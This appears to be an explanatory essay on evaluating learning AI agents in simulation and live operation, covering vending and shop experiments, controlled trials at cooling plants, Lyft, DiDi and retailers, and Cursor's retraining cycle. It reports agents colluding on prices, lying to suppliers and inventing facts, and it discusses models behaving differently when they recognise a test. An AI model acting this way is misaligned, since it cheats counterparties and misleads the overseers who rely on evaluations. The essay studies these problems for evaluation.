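Claude Opus 5 has the best single-machine result among recent reports. TechFeed, relaying a July 2026 article, gives its average final balance as 11,181.87 dollars, the highest on the leaderboard. A run now takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents work at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the round of 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about 7,400 dollars, Opus 5 second with about 7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third with about 3,200. Opus 5 therefore led the single-machine test but came second against rivals, although the margin was small and this was one round. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) appears to give Opus 5's single-machine average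 as its result in the competition.

A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. According to the same trade report, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors in the Arena and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In the company's other business simulations, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 engaged in less price-fixing than earlier models but also earned less. It calls the result a step forward in alignment (how well a model's conduct fits what people want of it) and a step back in performance.

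These models were frozen while they ran the simulated machine, so none of this is reward hacking in the strict sense. But if a business used the bank balance as a reward, training would favour whichever versions lied to suppliers most profitably, and those versions would pass a release gate based only on the balance. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the related criticism that tests which count only final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. It lists newer benchmarks that simulate online stores, a supermarket and a group of shops with a shared warehouse. Some of these score separate parts of the work or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

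### A real shop with customers who haggle

In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked with customers over the company's chat system. Employees of Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not reach the outside world. The shop was therefore real, but its supply side was partly simulated.

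The real customers quickly found that Claudius would give discounts when asked, a weakness the simulated customers could not have found. Claudius handed out discount codes, later lowered its quoted prices for people who mentioned the codes, and gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. The shop lost money over the month, most steeply after it bought a large batch of these cubes.

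*Vending-Bench* models a customer with three numbers and an adjustment for the weather. These simulated customers can buy less when the price goes up, but they can't ask for a better price, claim that a colleague got one, or order a heavy metal cube as a joke. The simulation lemma does not cover this gap, because it assumes that the simulator and the real task contain the same situations and actions. A company could have used sales data to correct an error in the simulator's elasticity. But the simulator left out haggling altogether, and a year of sales data from a machine that customers can't talk to would not have revealed the omission.

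Some failures carried over from simulation to live operation. Like the simulated agents, Claudius drifted into long, confused episodes. It invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It also sent customers to a payment account it had made up. A cautious reader of the simulation results could have expected this general kind of trouble, but hardly these details.

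The two sources show which kinds of failure the simulation missed, but they don't measure the gap between simulation and live operation exactly or show how many dollars it was worth. An exact measurement would require testing the same model with the same tools in both settings, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 is not among the models in the original benchmark's results. The two trials also had different customers, stock and supplies.

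Claudius could keep notes, so it might have learned from experience without any change to its weights, but it rarely did. For example, an employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

### New tools, new procedures and a lenient manager

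The second phase went better. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and new tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic considers the new procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to check the cost and delivery time before replying, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to machines in three cities.

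Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided on requests for special treatment. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Judged by discounts alone, Seymour Cash would have looked very successful. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have made money despite its AI manager.

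The manager ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and shared many of its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to sign. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. The refund shop would run a similar risk by using one copy of a model to approve refunds proposed by another, since a story that persuades one copy may well persuade the other.

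It is hard to say which change improved the results, because Anthropic replaced the model, the instructions and the tools over the same months, with no comparison group, and employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The agent still had no access to a payment interface, so a person checked every purchase before it went through. The improved figures therefore partly reflect human corrections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original idea as an agent that runs a business entirely on its own, though neither phase went that far.

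Anthropic's own employees may have been unusual customers, since they enjoyed looking for faults. The same may be true of most other customers, since Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines by that date, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the field. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. The machine they tested went bankrupt after they talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Several months of testing by one group of customers had not made the agent safe with a different group.

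### Shops with rent and staff

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with much higher costs. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. The founders say they want to learn what such an agent can and can't handle, and use the answers to improve their benchmarks.

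Shortly after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Their doubts look justified. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying a Bloomberg report, puts the early loss at about 13,000 dollars. Luna calculated that the shop had to take in around 500 dollars a day to break even. Rent alone is about 247 dollars a day, compared with 2 dollars for the simulated machine. In September, the article that Slashdot summarised described the shop as still without customers and losing money fast.

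Luna's mistakes included stocking too many kinds of scented candle and scheduling too few staff for a busy weekend. More seriously, it forgot rules it had written itself. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of those rules. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and handles personnel matters, and people at the company sort out the pay if Luna cancels a shift.

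Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona, has not done well either. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, the café lost 6,000 dollars while using Google's Gemini, which Andon Labs then replaced with a GPT model. In November 2026, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, language model fees matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

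*Vending-Bench* simulates a different business, so it would be unfair to treat these losses as a failed prediction. Many new shops run by people lose money too, and nobody opened a matching café with a human manager for comparison. But the simulation fairly clearly could not have tested whether an agent can attract customers, because the program gives each product a base level of sales every day. It also has no staff, such as a cook, who could object to an order like the one for eggs.

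### Agents that notice the test

An agent may act differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. Claude World, a secondary source, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" while planning its vending business and called the year-end notice "the simulation". It suggests that the model probably treated the scenario differently as a result.

That is plausible, but these remarks show only that the model described its surroundings correctly. To show that recognizing the simulation changed its behavior, a researcher would have to run the same business with and without the clues and compare what the agent did. A model might lie to a supplier because it thinks the supplier is a character in a game, but be honest with a real one. The simulation would then exaggerate the danger of live use. A model might also behave well because it expects somebody to read the logs, and the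 simulation would then hide the danger.

In the refund shop, the most obvious clues that it is a simulation would be invented names, round sums and customers who all write in the same style. Replaying real requests removes these clues, but old dates may still reveal the test. Shadow mode uses today's requests, but an agent that checks whether its refund has arrived will find that it hasn't. Real settings can also contain false clues. During its confused episode in the office shop, Claudius found that it was talking to people over a chat system, although it had been instructed to expect email.

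ZenML describes a compromise by Andon Labs, which copies the state of a real business at a given moment and continues the copy as a simulation it calls a digital clone. The agent starts with genuine records, past orders and messages, and researchers can restart from the same moment as often as they like. This should make the test harder for the agent to recognise at the start and easier to repeat. After the copy is made, however, the program has to simulate what customers and suppliers do, and its errors build up as the run gets longer.

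### Faults found before and during a shadow run

None of the shops tested a release procedure. *Governed Capability Evolution* tested one in a setting where researchers could plant faults and count how many the procedure caught. The embodied agent was a robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects in a physics simulator. The shadow stage, which accounted for 40% of the detected faults, had more realistic timing and context than the sandbox tests, but its "live" inputs were also simulated.

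For each of the three skills, the researchers prepared six good upgrades and eight faulty ones. Some faulty versions changed the format in which the rest of the system had to call them, and others required wider permissions, behaved more erratically or made the old version harder to restore. The shadow stage came after the sandbox, so its 40% are faults the sandbox had missed. The results don't show that the sandbox is the better detector, because nobody measured how many of the sandbox's detections a shadow run would have made by itself.

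The researchers compared three ways of running the arm over six rounds of upgrades.

| Approach | Tasks completed in the final round | Unsafe activations in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every upgrade at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Test each upgrade in stages | 67.4% | 0% |

Staged testing prevented the unsafe activations, but its effect on performance is less clear. The arm completed only about two percentage points more tasks with carefully tested upgrades than with none, and the results varied enough between runs that this difference could be chance. Most of the apparent improvement from upgrading disappeared under staged testing.

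The share of faulty versions the procedure caught varied between experiments. In the first, checks before activation blocked 18 of 24 (75%) and left the other six, which were borderline cases, to later stages. In another, the procedure stopped every faulty version under each of three sets of safety rules. That experiment also reports a "false accept rate" of 54% to 64%, which can't refer to accepted faulty versions if the procedure stopped them all. The accompanying explanation mentions stricter rules that reject good upgrades. If the figure measures those rejections, the procedure caught every fault but also rejected more than half of the good upgrades.

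The researchers also tested rollback. After activating an upgrade, they disturbed the arm's sensors, delayed its movements or changed the objects it had to handle, and the system then tried to return to the earlier version. It recovered a safe working state in 79.6% of attempts. The researchers recomputed decisions from the logs of the full procedure and calculated that the success rate would have been 58.3% without an advance check that the old version could still be restored. To check this method, they re-ran two other reduced versions of the procedure, and the results differed from the calculated ones by less than two percentage points.

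A robot arm can stop moving and reload its previous software with the cup still on the table. A refund agent's payments and promises remain after a rollback, so a rate of 79.6% in a simulator can't be assumed to apply to it. In either setting, checking in advance whether a rollback will work takes little effort. For example, before the refund shop releases a version that stores its cases in a new format, it can test whether the old version can read them.

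### Learning the wrong lesson from success

The arm received its upgrades as finished versions, and people made most of the changes at Anthropic's shop. Shao, Ren and colleagues instead studied agents that change themselves, and called the harmful outcome misevolution. Their simulated customer-service agent became much less safe after it stored one unreasonable but highly rated refund in its memory.

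The timing of the collapse is the most useful detail for anyone designing a test. The agent's safety held steady until round 60, so it would have passed a 50-round trial and five separate inspections along the way. More frequent inspections would have narrowed down when the change happened, but they would not have predicted it, because the harmful memory did not exist yet. Each inspection was also small. If an agent handles ten queries safely, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Some decline before round 60 may therefore have gone unnoticed.

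Claudius agreed with good advice but went back to its old habit within days. The customer-service agent had the opposite problem and drew a lasting conclusion from a refund it should have refused. Better memory would have helped Claudius but caused the customer-service agent's problem, so improving an agent's memory does not necessarily make it safer. Rewarding an unjustified refund with a high rating is one of the easier human reactions to simulate, and real customers could teach a refund agent the same lesson.

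The separate test with hand-written memories suggests that clearing an agent's memory can work as a rollback, at least when the harmful notes are the only thing that has changed. In the refund shop, it would also delete what the agent had learned about late parcels and honest customers. Restoring a dated copy from before the change would preserve more, if someone can tell when the change began.

### When a simulator predicts well

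Simulators can predict real performance closely. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated scenes for robots. The paper compares results in simulation with results on real robots across seven handling tasks and five types of policy. The average correlation was 0.911, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The average score for how badly the simulator misordered policies was 0.018, where zero is ideal.

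These robot tasks are easier to simulate than running a shop, because customers may change their behaviour when they learn that a seller is generous, while objects such as cups do not. The researchers also measured policies both in simulation and in the real world, which the vending trials did not do. Even so, a high correlation is mainly a reason to trust the simulator's ranking of policies. A simulator that overrated every policy by 20 percentage points would have a correlation of 1 but would still mislead anyone who used it to forecast profits. It would be good enough for deciding which of several versions should enter a canary release, but not for deciding how much money to set aside for wrongful refunds.

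A simulated failure is usually easier to interpret than a simulated success. If an agent approves false claims from crude simulated customers, it will probably approve them from people who lie better, unless the simulated case could never occur. An agent that rejects every crude lie may still accept a more convincing one. Claudius's successors did better at ordinary trade, as the rising scores in simulation would suggest, but reporters still persuaded the agent to give away everything in the machine.

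A business can measure how well its own simulator predicts. If the refund shop has released ten versions of its agent over the past two years, it can run each one through the simulator and compare the simulated payouts with those in its accounts, provided it did not use those accounts to build the simulator. Ten comparisons give only a rough answer. An agent that learns every night would produce hundreds of versions, but consecutive versions differ so little that most of the variation in payouts would come from the day's customers. The shop would have to choose versions several weeks apart to learn much.

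## Controlled trials in live operations

In a controlled trial, a business runs an old system and a new one under comparable live conditions and measures the difference. Several companies have done this with learning agents that run cooling plants, match drivers with riders or order stock. Some of the most detailed reports describe trials from around 2021. The agents in those trials are now outdated, but the methods used to test them are less so. In nearly every case, the company that built the agent also ran the trial and wrote the report.

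### Cooling without a simulator

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. The agent controlled chiller plants, which cool the water that carries heat out of large buildings. These plants normally follow fixed rules for when to switch equipment on and which temperatures and flow rates to aim for. The agent chose up to twelve of these settings every five minutes. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, so it received a higher reward when the plant used less energy.

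The team had no accurate simulator of the plants, so it had to train the agent on the plants' records. Operation under the fixed rules had produced less than a year of data, and each day of live operation added only about 300 readings. The team retrained the agent every day to include the newest data.

The agent relied on an ensemble, in this case ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. Each network predicted the plant's energy use over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures. Wide disagreement among the ten networks meant that the prediction was uncertain. Every five minutes, the agent went through these steps:

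1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which respected 59 fixed constraints on its actions.
2. It predicted the energy use and the 24 constrained quantities for each combination.
3. It discarded every combination that might break a limit. To be cautious, it added a margin of one standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average. If the limit for a water temperature was 45°F, the average prediction 44.7 and the standard deviation 0.5, it counted the result as 45.2 and rejected the combination.
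4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to gather new data.

Control returned to the fixed rules if no combination remained or if the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Staff at either company could also stop the agent by hand, after which Trane had to flip a switch before the agent could resume.

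The agent could guarantee that it would respect the 59 constraints on its actions, but it could only predict whether the 24 constraints on sensor readings would hold. The facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so formally. Some constraints contradicted each other, which left the agent with no permitted action. The engineers also noticed that the fixed rules were producing actions that the agent was forbidden to take. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints, so the safety limits changed during the project.

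The engineers used only hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, because the networks had a horizon of only 15 minutes. A chiller could not start or stop more than once every two hours, a limit that protected the equipment.

### A model that ignored its own actions

Before release, the engineers found that their early models' predictions did not depend on the agent's settings. The old records came from fixed rules that had used many of the same settings throughout, so a model could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand for cooling alone. Such a model would pass an ordinary accuracy test on past data, but an agent could not use it to compare settings because it would predict the same energy use for all of them.

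To detect the problem, the engineers borrowed an idea from software testing. They took a record, changed one setting, and checked whether the model's prediction changed as expected. For example, when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. A model that predicts no change when a chiller is switched off at 200 tons fails the check. The engineers collected a few dozen such relationships from specialists and past data, then combined the results of the checks into one score, which became the main criterion for releasing new models.

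To fix the models, the engineers cut the sensor readings they used from 176 to 50 and used separate sub-networks for different predictions. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The models still misjudged the effect of the water pumps, so the engineers also stopped training them on records from the fixed rules, although these outnumbered the agent's records by about ten to one. The agent's records were more useful because the agent had varied its settings.

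These checks cover only the relationships somebody thought to list, and the agent found others. At one point, a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor used to check whether the water was too warm. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at the permitted 45°F and saved energy. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight, the same setting would produce water at 47°F until the agent learned to change it or the fixed rules took over.

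### Savings of 9% and 13%

The trials took place at a university, where one plant cooled several buildings, and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. The agent and the fixed rules controlled the plant on alternate days. Because a week has an odd number of days, both ran on every day of the week over the course of the trial. The researchers dropped the first two hours after every handover, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

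The agent used about 9% less energy than the fixed rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the limits about as often. Engineers had tuned the fixed rules before the trials, so the agent might save more at a plant where the rules are poorly tuned.

If an agent is retrained daily and controls a plant every second day for three months, about 45 versions of it may run the plant. The trials therefore tested the whole arrangement of retraining, checks and fallback rather than any one version. This is a reasonable way to test a learning agent, because the business will keep using the arrangement as versions are replaced. But the arrangement also included engineers who repaired software and cleaned data during the trials, so a building owner who bought the agent without the engineers might get a different result.

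Savings at one site grew over time. The agent may have been learning, but Luo and colleagues write that software fixes and cooler autumn weather could also explain the increase. The trial cannot separate these three explanations. The team had no time to test the parts of the system individually, so nobody knows whether an agent frozen after the first month would have saved just as much. The results are also a limited guide to savings over a full year, because both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the agent saved least when it was hot and the equipment was already working near capacity.

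### Why ride-hailing companies test whole cities

A chiller plant can have only one controller at a time, so the obvious design is to alternate between the old and new controllers. A ride-hailing company could instead split its riders into two groups, but both groups would draw on the same drivers. Suppose 100 drivers can each take one request in an hour, and 120 requests come in. The company sends half to a new matching program and half to the old one. If the new program claims drivers faster, it may serve all 60 of its riders and leave 40 drivers for the other group. The test would show the new program serving 50% more riders than the old one, although the total would still be 100.

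When two groups of riders in a trial share drivers, the trial can also hide a real improvement. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program that distributes drivers better across a city helps riders in both groups. Lyft therefore ran switchback tests on whole regions.

The paper gives a simplified version of the design. For each region, a random draw decides which program runs from midnight to one o'clock on Monday, and the other program runs for the following hour. A new draw decides the next pair of hours, and so on through the week. The second week reverses every assignment, so over the two weeks each program runs once in every hour of the week. Lyft discarded the data from just before and just after each switch.

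One-hour windows were too short. The new program can move drivers only by assigning them passengers going the right way, and most measures took two to three hours to settle after it was switched on, so Lyft needed windows of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour windows but only 33 complete five-hour ones, so each test took much longer to produce a reliable result. Lyft eventually switched the program on and off for a month in all its regions.

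### Lyft's matching program

Lyft's learner estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. In the paper's example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, so the estimate is the average, $225. The learner values a trip by adding the fare to the estimate for the destination and subtracting the estimate for the driver's current location.

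Suppose the driver in Oakland, where estimated later earnings are 225 dollars, could take a 45-dollar trip to a place with an estimate of 200 dollars or a 30-dollar trip to a place with an estimate of 230. Leaving aside cancellations and the discount for later earnings, the first trip is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = 20 dollars and the second 30 + 230 − 225 = 35. The lower-fare trip is better because it leaves the driver somewhere busier. The learner also uses the result to correct its estimate for Oakland. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would add a tenth of the 35 dollars, raising the estimate to 228.50. It makes such corrections continuously while it works, so it is a learning agent in the strictest sense.

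Every few seconds, a conventional optimiser collects the waiting riders and available drivers and finds the set of pairs with the highest total value. Lyft already used this optimiser, and the learner changed only the values it works with. The paper gives an example of why this is better than serving riders in turn. Driver A is three minutes from the first rider and ten from the second, while driver B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. Sending B, the nearer driver, to the first rider leaves A for the second, and the drivers spend 2 + 10 = 12 minutes driving to pickups. The other pairing takes 3 + 5 = 8 minutes. Lyft decided against a deep neural network for estimating the values because it wanted a more transparent method for such a critical system.

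In the 2021 tests, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13% in relative terms, which would be a drop from 5% to 4.35%, for example. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the program everywhere.

The annual revenue figure is weaker evidence than the 13% because Lyft extrapolated it from a short test, using internal models that outsiders cannot check. All but one of the paper's authors were current or former Lyft employees. The tests also took place during the recovery from the pandemic, when drivers were often scarce, which was the problem the project aimed to solve. The learner would probably add less when drivers are plentiful, because sending the nearest one already works well.

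### DiDi's simulator and its live results

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar program at DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. An optimiser pairs drivers with requests every two seconds, using the Hungarian algorithm. Every ten seconds, the learner updates its estimates of what a driver can expect to earn from each location.

The learned estimates start at zero, so they are unreliable early in the day. DiDi therefore increased their weight through the day as the learner collected data. In the settings DiDi found by simulation for one large city, the estimates counted for 57% at the start of the day and 99% at the end, and the fare made up the rest.

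DiDi tested the program in its own simulator, using real records from three days. It then tested the program live for two weeks in five cities, switching between the new and the old program every three hours. Both tests included the same two large cities, so their simulated and live gains can be compared directly.

| City and measure | Gain in the simulator | Gain in the live test |
|---|---|---|
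| City I, driver income | 4.28% | 1.98% |
| City I, requests completed | 3.57% | 0.26% |
| City I, requests accepted by drivers | 7.08% | 0.09% |
| City II, driver income | 1.36% | 1.26% |
| City II, requests completed | 1.64% | 0.68% |
| City II, requests accepted by drivers | 3.46% | 0.53% |

The simulator predicted the direction of every change correctly, and Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues call it fairly realistic for that reason. This description is generous, because although the simulator predicted City II's driver income almost exactly, it overstated the gain in accepted requests in City I about eightyfold. Part of the gap between the simulated and live results has causes other than the simulator's inaccuracy. The live version of the new program lacked some features and had to follow business rules that suited the old program, which itself differed from the version in the simulator.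 The three-hour windows may also have been too short. If DiDi's cities took as long to settle as Lyft's, much of the test measured the transition between programs.

Driver income rose by an average of 1.34% across the five cities. DiDi weighted this average by the number of requests, 86% of which came from the two large cities. Weighting each city equally gives 0.58%. In City V, one of the two smallest markets, income fell by 0.74%, and completed and accepted requests also fell. The published results don't include margins of error for individual cities, so this loss may be due to chance. The researchers suspect that simple matching already works well where drivers and riders are sparse. A company that rolled out the program everywhere because of the average might therefore make results slightly worse in some places.

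In late December 2021, DiDi made the program its main dispatcher in one large city abroad. It could no longer alternate between the program and the old method there, so it compared the city with a weighted combination of other cities that still used the old method, and estimated an improvement of about 5.3%. This figure is hard to interpret because it refers to an undisclosed mixture of measures over a short period that began around the New Year holidays. The researchers suggest that it exceeds the earlier result because frequent switching hides long-term benefits, but they also mention seasonal changes.

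The live tests don't show how much the continued learning contributed, because they compared the learner with a conventional program. DiDi's simulation also included a neural network that was trained on past data and then frozen. In that simulation, the learner raised driver income more than the frozen network in two cities (4.3% against 2.9%, and 4.2% against 3.1%) and slightly less in the third (1.4% against 1.5%). This is only weak evidence that continued learning helped, because the two programs also differed in other ways.

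### From simulated orders to real warehouses

Ordering stock is better suited to simulation than selling to customers who haggle. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator that Amazon researchers built from past records. It assumes that customer demand, prices and delivery times do not depend on how much the retailer orders, so it can replay a past year with different orders and calculate what would have been in the warehouse each week. If the assumption holds, the retailer can evaluate any ordering policy this way, without the importance weights that make off-policy evaluation unreliable on long tasks.

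The records still omit demand for products that had sold out, the problem that Parikh and colleagues describe. An online shop can also use page views to estimate this demand. Suppose 1,000 people view a kettle while it is in stock and 50 buy it. If another 400 view it after it sells out, the shop can estimate that it lost 20 sales. This assumes that the people who saw the sold-out kettle would have bought it at the same rate.

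Deliveries are more troublesome because a supplier may send only 75 of the 100 units ordered, possibly in several shipments, as Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*. They added a model that predicts how much of an order arrives and when. This model learned from orders placed under the old policy, so it might fail when a new policy orders different quantities, and only a live test could show whether it does.

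Andaz and colleagues ran a large A/B test in the supply chain of a big online retailer. They report that the delivery model remained accurate for orders placed by the new policy, and that the policy outperformed conventional methods. The reward was sales revenue minus the cost of purchases, so the policy could order more stock than before if the extra sales covered the cost.

An ordinary A/B test is easier to justify for stock than for taxis, because two products do not usually compete for the same units. The groups can still affect each other, since a customer who finds one kettle sold out may buy another from the other group. The agent in these papers learned mainly before the live test, so the test provides evidence about the simulation gap but little evidence about learning after launch.

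### Alibaba's stock orders in 2024 and 2025

In a more recent case, Alibaba's agent now orders stock for more than 100,000 products on its Tmall shopping platform. According to *DeepStock* (2026), Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. The agent stays fixed between retrainings, which leaves more time for testing than daily updates would.

The agent sets a target for total stock, and a formula turns the target into an order. If the target is 500 units, the warehouses hold 320 and another 100 are on their way, the order is 80. If the stock exceeds the target, the order is zero. Staff can see the reason for an order more easily than if a network had produced the number 80 directly. The formula also speeds up training, because the network does not have to learn this logic.

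In a pilot in July 2024, the agent reduced the time that products sat in the warehouse by 9.5 days, and the share of days on which they were sold out fell by 0.83 percentage points. But *DeepStock* says that Alibaba had picked the products, a tenth of its international range, because they were doing badly. Products chosen when they are doing badly tend to recover somewhat anyway. Comparing them with other products removes this effect only if the others were doing equally badly.

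The full rollout in April 2025 brought much smaller gains. Storage time fell by one day for international products and two days for domestic ones, with no change in how often products sold out. These figures compare the new system with a simulation of the old one, because the old one no longer controlled any products. In the summer of 2025, storage time for international products was 20% lower than a year before, but that difference also reflects anything else that changed at Alibaba. The company estimates that it now holds about 350 million yuan less stock, which saves roughly 13 million yuan a year in financing costs.

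### Documented deployments and the size of their gains

A report is useful evidence of live deployment if it explains what the learner controlled, how the company introduced it, which safeguards it had and how the company measured its effect. The reports on the cooling trials, Lyft and DiDi largely meet this standard, but many papers that claim real-world results fall short of it. For example, researchers have tested programs for selling large blocks of shares on detailed records from the Nasdaq exchange, but the programs made no real trades and so had no effect on prices. Some studies of automated advertising mention industrial use but report results only on stored data.

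In the documented cases, the learner usually controls a small part of a system that already worked.

| System | What the learner supplies | What rules or conventional software decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling plants | Most settings, based on predicted energy use and sensor readings | Permitted settings, number of chillers, takeover after a fault |
| Lyft and DiDi | Estimated future earnings of a driver in each place | Which driver serves which rider |
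| Amazon's stock policy | Quantity to order | Rounding to the supplier's minimum and batch sizes |
| Alibaba's stock orders | Target for total stock | The order that follows from the target |
| Meta's advertising bids | A few dozen numbers in a bidding formula | Each bid, which the formula calculates |

This division limits the damage a bad update can do. A wrong estimate at Lyft can send a driver to the wrong district but cannot assign two riders to one driver. The division also limits the gains, because the old system had already captured most of the available benefit. Meta tuned its bidding formula on stored data and then tested the result in two one-week trials, each with about 50 billion displayed advertisements. The platform's main performance measure rose by 0.17% and 0.16%. At YouTube, a change in how a learner picks candidate videos increased viewing time by 0.85%. Gains over a good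 existing system are typically no more than one or two per cent, which is still worth a lot of money at the scale of these companies.

The larger figures tend to come from small or unusual settings. A Chinese hotel chain raised revenue per room by 11.8% in a 2015 trial of a learner that set the average discount, but the trial covered only five hotels. In Alibaba's advertising business, ten advertisers with no keywords in common got 35% more purchases for their money when they used a learning program to bid. When a thousand competing advertisers used it, the gain was only 6%, because the programs were bidding against one another. A revised program that also rewarded the group's total result raised the gain to 13%. A canary release can likewise overstate an agent's benefit if the agent does well only while few others use it.

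Companies also choose which trials to publish, which can inflate the average published gain even if they report every figure honestly. Suppose a type of agent has a true benefit of 0.5%, and each trial measures it with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If companies publish only statistically significant gains, about one trial in six will appear, and the average reported gain will be about 1.25%, two and a half times the true benefit. We don't know how many unsuccessful trials remain unpublished. DiDi's report of losses in a small city and the cooling team's account of its useless early models make those two papers more credible, but both papers still report eventual success.

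The trials were also short compared with the time a business would use the agents. Two weeks in a city is too short to show whether drivers leave because the program keeps sending them to districts they dislike. Three months at a chiller plant is too short to show whether frequent changes of settings wear out the pumps. Lyft's month-long trial could not show how a competitor would respond to shorter waiting times, because Lyft returned to the old program every few hours. Longer observation also has a drawback, as Alibaba's figures illustrate, because by the time a company has a full year of results, it has usually switched off the system it would need for comparison.

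## Records of systems that kept learning after launch

Records of systems in ordinary use can cover longer periods than controlled trials, but they seldom include a comparison group. Most come from the companies involved, which decide what to disclose. Three cases are unusually well documented. Cursor's coding agent learns from its users several times a day. OpenAI trained a chatbot update partly on users' ratings, and its staff then chose to release it. Economists studied pricing software at German petrol stations from the outside, through the prices it set.

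### A coding agent that learns from its users

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe each five-hour cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The editor records how users react to the agent's work, and Cursor converts these reactions into rewards and calculates new weights. Cursor then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, in case the update has unexpectedly made the agent worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

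Cursor keeps the cycle short because users' reactions are most useful for training the version that caused them. Training on reactions to an older version would make learning harder and would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Even fresh reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large number of them.

Cursor reports an A/B test on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't state the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. The figures suggest a modest improvement, but outsiders can't check it.

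### Two ways to avoid a penalty

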